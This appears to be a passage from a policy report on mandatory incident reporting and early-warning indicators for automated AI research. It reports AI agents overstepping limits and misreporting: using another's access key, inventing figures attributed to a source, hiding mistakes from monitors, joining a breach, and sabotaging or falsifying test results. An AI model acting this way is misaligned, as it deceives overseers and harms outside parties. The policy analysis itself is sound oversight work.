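The timetable is weak because it is likely to give the worst cases the most time. OpenAI says it would have put the Hugging Face breach on the slowest track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The SEC's rule for brokers does the opposite, shortening the deadline as the broker's position gets worse.

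OpenAI has a good reason to go slowly in complex cases, because another company may need time to repair its systems before attackers read about the weaknesses. OpenAI can also publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating. But the need for repairs is mainly a reason to delay publication. OpenAI could send a confidential report to an agency within a day and release the public version after the repairs.

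The framework also leaves the decision to the company. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that an overruled employee can appeal to senior leadership, but those leaders would also be embarrassed by publication. CNA reports that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. Under the new framework they could make the same choice, although more of their staff would be entitled to object.

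OpenAI does not present the framework as a substitute for law. Kai Chen, who leads its alignment research, told Fried and Sabin that OpenAI acted voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, and that he hoped its work would inform regulation. The company also says it is working on proposals for reporting such incidents to the US government.

The first six reports are more candid than public relations required. One describes a model that used somebody else's access key, failed to find the figures it was looking for, invented them and attributed them to the source it had been asked to use. Another gives rates as well as an anecdote. OpenAI's monitoring found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15 percent of the summaries it checked while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The later model may have behaved better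 or hidden its misbehaviour better, and an agency that had received both figures could at least have asked OpenAI how it knew which explanation was right.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Two days after OpenAI published its framework, the think tank GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* argues that current state and EU rules do not reliably ensure that developers report serious incidents, that outsiders investigate them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. It makes seven recommendations:

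1. Make near misses reportable.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

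The first two would have made the most difference to the legal position in 2026. All four main cases arose, or may have arisen, before release or during testing, and three did little or no harm. The threshold for reporting would need as much thought as the duty itself, because if every odd form submission counted as a near miss, developers that run millions of tests could overwhelm an agency with reports, much as banks do with reports of suspicious transactions.

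The fourth and fifth recommendations deal partly with late detection. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible, and a reliable label on the agents' traffic might have shown this sooner. In late September, Anthropic could find a false tip from July only because it still had the transcript. But preserved records help only if someone reads them, and GovAI's list does not expressly include a duty to search them.

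Labels and logs will also work badly for models that anyone can download and run. Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the developer of such a model can't see what its users' agents are doing. They want reporting duties to extend to businesses that deploy agents as well as developers that train models.

OpenAI's outside investigation shows why GovAI wants independent investigations. The research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had handled the incident. Still, much of what the public knows about how the agents cooperated comes from their work, and OpenAI had no obligation to allow it.

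Anthropic's experience illustrates the case for a safe harbour. It found the visa applications itself and told the government within about two weeks. The White House then issued a statement about the "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to volunteer such information. The EU offers a little reassurance. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission can still investigate what the report describes.

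GovAI's last recommendation matters most if reports are confidential. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing transcripts the same month. Matias and Zhang write that developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before. If OpenAI had told only an agency, and the agency had kept the report to itself, Anthropic might not have started looking, and the Philadelphia police might never have learned where their false tip came from. An agency that promises secrecy would have to warn the other developers itself, without naming the one that reported, and soon enough for them to check their own logs.

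## Which AI indicators could be reported, and how a scheme would have to differ

The incident reports of 2026 described what AI agents had already done. Several groups of researchers want developers to report measurements too, because these might start to change before anything goes wrong, as a broker's capital shrinks before the broker fails. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) set out 14 ways to measure how much AI research AI systems now do, and how this affects the pace of progress and human oversight. They worry about an "oversight gap", the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. If AI systems write ten times as much code and people still review the same number of lines, the gap grows.

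Some of the 14 indicators need little secrecy, because developers already publish good test results to attract customers. Chan, Padarath and colleagues pick out four for confidential reporting to governments: AI use in high-stakes decisions, AI subversion incidents, the distribution of computing power, and capital's share of research spending.

### Four measures of automated research

AI use in high-stakes decisions can be measured by survey. Whenever a company makes a major choice, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model, the staff involved report whether an AI system proposed the options, supplied the analysis, or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. They also report how closely anyone checked the AI system's work. The company could attach these questions to the form that managers already sign. However, the answers depend on judgement, and researchers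 may play down the AI system's role to protect their own reputations. The measure also doesn't show whether the decisions were good. If an AI system chooses more of the experiments but chooses them badly, research may not be speeding up.

AI subversion incidents are attempts by AI systems to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, hiding a backdoor in code or manipulating a test result. An agent that falsifies a result inside the company counts even if it never touches an outside system. The developer records what the agent tried to do, how staff found out, how much damage it did or could have done, and whether it seemed to be pursuing a goal or to have misunderstood its instructions.

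The number of reported incidents depends heavily on detection. Suppose agents make 50 attempts at misbehavior in one quarter and the developer catches 20 percent of them, so it reports 10. In the next quarter they make only 30, but better monitoring catches 60 percent, so the developer reports 18 even though the agents behaved better.

The distribution of computing power shows how much a developer uses for training, experiments, testing and inference (running a finished model). Inference can serve customers or the company's own researchers. If internal inference grows much faster than inference for customers, AI systems are probably doing more of the research, rather than the company simply getting bigger. Developers track computing power closely because it costs so much, so this data is fairly easy to collect. But a new model that does the same work with half the computing power would make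 automation seem to fall. Developers may also classify the same work differently. When an agent runs an experiment, one company could count it as inference and another as experimentation.

Capital's share is the simplest of the four to calculate:

capital's share = computing costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

As AI systems take over work from people, R&D spending should shift from salaries to computing power. Developers already keep the accounts needed to report this, and tax rules define R&D in a standard way. However, computing's share of spending also rises when chips become more expensive or when a company is paying for a large training run.

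Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their measures lag, because they record automation that has already happened. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, calls the automation of AI research the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. These views are compatible, because a measure that lags automation can still give early warning of the gains in capability that automation may bring.

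### Other proposals, and who should receive the reports

The paper on an intelligence explosion by Chan, Winter and colleagues asks for a wider range of information. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Developers could report three kinds of information about it:

- how likely it is, including how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research
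- whether it has begun, including the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace of efficiency gains
- how well people oversee automated research, including how a company decides to use AI systems more widely inside the company, and what incidents they cause

The spending figures would help determine whether progress would accelerate or fade once AI systems do all the research. Each improvement would add to the supply of research labour, but further improvements would also become harder to find. Economists describe this balance with a number, *r*: progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The paper cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research, but in two of them the range of uncertainty extends below 1, so it is not yet clear which would happen.

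*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a scheme for reporting AI capabilities that have both harmful and beneficial uses, such as finding flaws in software. Anyone who found evidence of one would report it to a central coordinator, either voluntarily or under a legal duty. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", who would analyse them and respond. For instance, if a model turned out to be good at breaking into hospital equipment, the manufacturers could start repairs before the model's release. The coordinator would be responsible for passing warnings on, which nobody did with the state trooper's report on the Chevrolet Cobalt. But it would still have to recognise which reports are noteworthy, which NHTSA's staff had also failed to do.

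Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, sort information by who should see it.

| Information | Government | Other developers and outside experts |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment, such as planned training runs, computing power and training methods | Yes | No |
| Risks and harms, such as test results, incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | Yes | Yes |
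| Mitigations, such as safeguards, security standards and staff screening | Yes | Yes |

A developer would receive its competitors' safety information only if it contributed its own. This gives companies a reason to take part, although Kolt and colleagues accept that safety information and trade secrets overlap. For example, a new method for making models follow instructions is both a safety measure and a valuable trade secret.

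They want a government recipient that can keep secrets, understand what it reads, and act on it impartially. No agency in the existing schemes clearly meets all these requirements. NIST, for example, has technical staff but does not regulate developers.

Companies may also be more candid with an agency that can't punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration had NASA run its best-known voluntary reporting scheme because NASA does not regulate airlines, according to Wei and Heim's study of reporting in nine safety-critical industries. That scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when NASA ran a similar scheme for American railways, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, so a trusted recipient was clearly not enough to persuade most of them. A legal duty would make companies take part, but it would not make them candid. An agency without regulatory powers would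 also need a quick way to alert one that has them.

### An invented quarterly filing

The table shows how the four measures might look in a filing from an imaginary developer. It also gives the number of hours AI agents worked, so that an official can calculate an incident rate.

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| R&D spending on computing power | $1.2 billion | $1.75 billion |
| R&D spending on staff | $600 million | $560 million |
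| Other R&D spending | $200 million | $190 million |
| **Capital's share** | **60%** | **70%** |
| Total computing power, in units | 100 | 125 |
| Used for training, experiments and testing | 60% | 54% |
| **Used for internal inference** | **10%** | **18%** |
| Used for customers | 30% | 28% |
| High-stakes decisions | 20 | 25 |
| **Decisions that adopted an AI recommendation with little change** | **4** | **10** |
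| Hours worked by AI agents | 2 million | 5 million |
| **Subversion incidents** | **12** | **15** |
| Severe subversion incidents | 0 | 1 |

The rise in capital's share is weak evidence by itself, because a 50 percent increase in the price of computing power, with nothing else changed, would have raised the share to 69 percent. But spending on staff fell, and internal inference grew from 10 units to 22.5, while computing power for customers grew only from 30 units to 35. The share of decisions that followed an AI system's recommendation also rose from 20 to 40 percent. Together these figures suggest that AI systems are doing more of the research.

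The number of subversion incidents rose by a quarter, but the rate halved, from six per million hours to three. The lower rate might reassure an official, but the last row also lists a severe incident. If an agent altered the results of a safety test, the official should ask about that before considering the other figures in the filing.

The official should not have to wait for the end of the quarter to learn of such an incident. A law could therefore require a notice within 72 hours, the deadline for hedge funds, in either of two cases:

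- the developer discovers a severe subversion incident
- average internal inference over seven days reaches twice its level of 60 days earlier

If internal inference normally doubles every four months, it grows by about 41 percent in 60 days. Even the faster growth in the table, if steady, would be about 70 percent over the same period. The second trigger should therefore respond to a sudden jump but not to ordinary growth.

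For example, the developer might use 25 units for internal inference on 10 June and give its researchers a much better model in July. If internal inference then reaches 50 units on 9 August, the notice would be due by 12 August, whereas the quarterly filing covering August would arrive in mid-November if developers had 45 days to prepare it. The first notice could be short, with details to follow, as in European cyber-security law.

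A developer could avoid the second trigger by introducing the model more slowly or by classing some of the work as "experiments". Goodhart's law applies to this trigger as it does to capital ratios. The word "severe" needs a definition too. Wei and Heim describe state laws that exempted thefts of encrypted data from reporting, and companies then did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13 percent in states that closed this gap.

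### The cost of delay

A quarterly figure can be badly out of date when the quantity it measures grows quickly. Under the timetable above, a figure for 31 March would reach the agency by 15 May, and the next figure would not be due until 14 August. The March figure is thus six weeks old when it arrives and four and a half months old just before its replacement does. If the quantity grows steadily, the March figure understates it by a factor of

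2^(age ÷ doubling time)

A quantity that doubles every four months is already about 1.3 times the reported figure when the report arrives. By mid-August, 4.5 months after the measurement, it is 2^(4.5 ÷ 4), or about 2.2, times that figure, so an agency that reads "100 units" should assume the current value is about 220.

Four months is a reasonable doubling time to use in an example. Chan, Winter and colleagues say that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024, which would make the factor 2.8. They put the doubling time for training efficiency at about four and a half months, which would make the factor 2.

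The formula does not suit percentages, which cannot keep doubling, but percentages can go out of date even faster. On this timetable, an agency could still have been using Anthropic's March figure of 1 percent for lightly supervised research in the month when it reached 26 percent.

Delay would also matter more as AI progress sped up, which is when a warning would be most needed. In the paper's simple model of fully automated research, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start and a doubling takes about two weeks. A four-and-a-half-month-old measurement of software quality would then miss about five doublings, and so understate it by a factor of roughly 30. The model leaves out shortages of computing power and data, so this is closer to a worst case than a forecast, but any quarterly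 scheme would be too slow if progress were this fast.

If an indicator doubles every four months, monthly filings due ten days after the month ends would reduce the greatest understatement from a factor of 2.2 to about 1.3. Monthly filing seems feasible for computing power, which software already tracks, but managers surveyed every month would soon give careless answers. It makes sense to collect computing figures monthly, survey managers quarterly, and rely on event notices for sudden changes.

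### Where finance is a poor guide

An analyst can compare thousands of American banks and see which ones stand out, but only a handful of developers would file on frontier AI. An agency could compensate by getting to know each one well. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some companies, much as US nuclear regulators station inspectors at power plants. An on-site auditor could check whether the developer had classed an agent's work correctly, and whether the company was understating automation for fear of government intervention. But an auditor who spends years inside one company may come to see its problems as its managers do.

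The lack of past failures to show which figures matter is harder to make up for. Near misses, which the GovAI brief also recommends that developers report, are a possible substitute. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If developers reported them, an agency might learn within a few years whether near misses become more common after jumps in internal inference. But small failures may have different causes from large ones, so a thousand mistaken form submissions may reveal nothing about an agent that conceals sabotage.

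Until there is better evidence, any trigger is partly a guess, so it should lead to questions rather than penalties. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems substantially automate more than 50 percent of AI research. They also warn against automatic triggers, because AI systems have already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed. But a trigger without automatic consequences is easy to ignore. One compromise is to require the agency to meet the developer within ten days and record what it decided and why. NHTSA's experience suggests that someone outside the agency would have to check that it did so.

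Good indicators for AI also become less useful quickly. When MMLU, a widely used test of expert knowledge, appeared in 2020, the best-known model scored about 43 percent. By 2023 a successor scored 86 percent, close to human experts, and the test was no longer useful for distinguishing between the leading models. Net capital, by contrast, has served as a warning sign for brokers for more than half a century.

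A law could deal with this by keeping the broad categories fixed and letting the agency update the list of measures every year. Each change would interrupt the series, so developers would need to report both the old and new measures for a few quarters. The agency would also have to act quickly, because a measure of AI research that took as long to come into force as the 2024 changes to Form PF could be useless by the time anyone reported it.

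AI filings would also be unusually valuable to thieves. A rival could use the distribution of computing power to work out when a developer plans to train its next model, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from a subversion report how to get past the developer's monitoring. Kolt and colleagues recommend giving each recipient only the information it needs. Other developers would learn what an agent did but not how its developer had trained it, and only some government agencies would see reports on dangerous capabilities. The developer could keep the most sensitive logs and let officials read them on site, as banks now do with some documents. Dividing the information would make it less useful, however, because the four measures work best together. If one agency saw only the spending and another only the incidents, neither could interpret the invented filing as a whole.

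Finally, few officials have the expertise to interpret these figures, and developers can pay far more for people who have it. Congress could fund the agency with a charge on developers, as it funds the Office of Financial Research with a charge on large banks, but a charge on a few companies gives each company some influence over the agency's budget. The agency could also borrow outside experts. Kolt and colleagues want such experts to advise governments on what to collect. But many of the people who best understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to.

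### Why industry totals protect little

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments might collect the four measures as industry-wide totals. A total hides a company's figure from people outside the industry, but much less effectively from competitors, who can subtract their own figures.

Suppose three developers use 10, 20 and 30 units of computing power for internal inference, and the agency publishes the total of 60. The smallest developer can subtract its own 10 and learn that its two rivals use 50 between them. If it can estimate one rival's use from public information about data centres, it can work out the other's. If the total rises to 85 the next quarter and its own use hasn't changed, it knows that its rivals' combined use has grown by half. With only two filers, each would learn the other's figure exactly. With more filers, the total would reveal less about each one,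 but the industry has few other developers to add.

The agency could publish a broad range, such as "50 to 100 units", but this would hide the growth from the public as well as from rivals. It could also wait a year before publishing. But if the quantity doubles every four months, a year-old figure would be an eighth of the current one.

Totals can also hide changes at individual companies that an early-warning scheme should detect. If the smallest developer triples its use to 30 units while the largest cuts its use to 10, the total stays at 60. The agency therefore needs each company's figure, and totals are useful mainly for informing the public about the industry.

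### Objections to reporting AI indicators

Developers can reasonably complain about the burden. They already face duties in California and the EU, with New York's about to begin, and such duties have multiplied in other industries. Wei and Heim report that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements to report cyber incidents, some of which overlap. However, two of the four measures come largely from figures that developers already keep. Detecting subversion would take more work, but a company whose agents work millions of hours needs to do that anyway. A law could also cover only companies at the frontier of automated research, as Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest. The complaint is really about duplication, since adding indicators to the summaries that California already collects would be less burdensome than creating another filing.

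A more serious objection is that the data may not be very useful. Each measure is ambiguous, and companies will calculate it differently. An agency can partly avoid this problem by comparing each developer with its own past, because real changes will still show up if the company keeps its definitions constant. Some evidence also suggests that compulsory reporting helps even when the reports are imperfect. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that identity theft complaints fell by about 10 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general, possibly because the requirement made companies more careful. This finding may not apply to AI, however, because identity theft is common and provided many cases to learn from.

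Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe a version of the objection that has no complete answer. AI systems might do nearly all of the research while progress still depended on people for one task, such as choosing the research's overall direction. Once AI systems took over that task too, progress could speed up dramatically, but the measures would barely rise because they were already high. Developers could report which important tasks people still do, which would show an agency which tasks to watch but not how soon AI systems would take over the last of them.

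Developers will also worry that plaintiffs could use the filings in court. They may therefore keep fewer records or run fewer safety tests, which would leave both them and the agency knowing less. A scheme could follow the US cyber-incident act and protect the report but not the underlying logs. For AI, it would also have to require developers to keep those logs, since they could otherwise protect themselves by deleting them. Protecting the report is fair to injured people only if they can get the evidence some other way, and they may never learn that the evidence exists because the report is secret.

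With so few companies to oversee, the agency could easily become too close to them. Wei and Heim note that the cooperative relationship behind aviation's voluntary schemes might raise fears of regulatory capture in AI, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Outside auditors could examine how the agency handled a sample of filings, and a second agency could hold copies, though each extra copy adds a risk of leaks. A government could also use its powers for its own ends. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could let it slow every developer except a favoured one. Confidential filings would make this easier to hide, because nobody outside could check whether the favoured company's figures were better.

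The case for publishing the indicators is that automated AI research could affect everyone, and people can't debate a danger that only a few officials can measure. The argument for secrecy in financial regulation also applies poorly to AI, because news that computing takes 70 percent of a developer's research budget is unlikely to set off anything like a bank run.

Publicity could also do harm. Developers who learn that a rival has automated half of its research may cut corners to catch up, and governments that fear a foreign lead might do the same or worse. Attackers could learn from reports of subversion how to defeat a developer's monitoring. These are good reasons to keep incident details and the distribution of computing power secret, but much weaker reasons to withhold capital's share, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider only moderately sensitive because it exposes no particular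 technique. Each developer could publish its own figure after a few months' delay, and outsiders could check it against what the company tells its investors.
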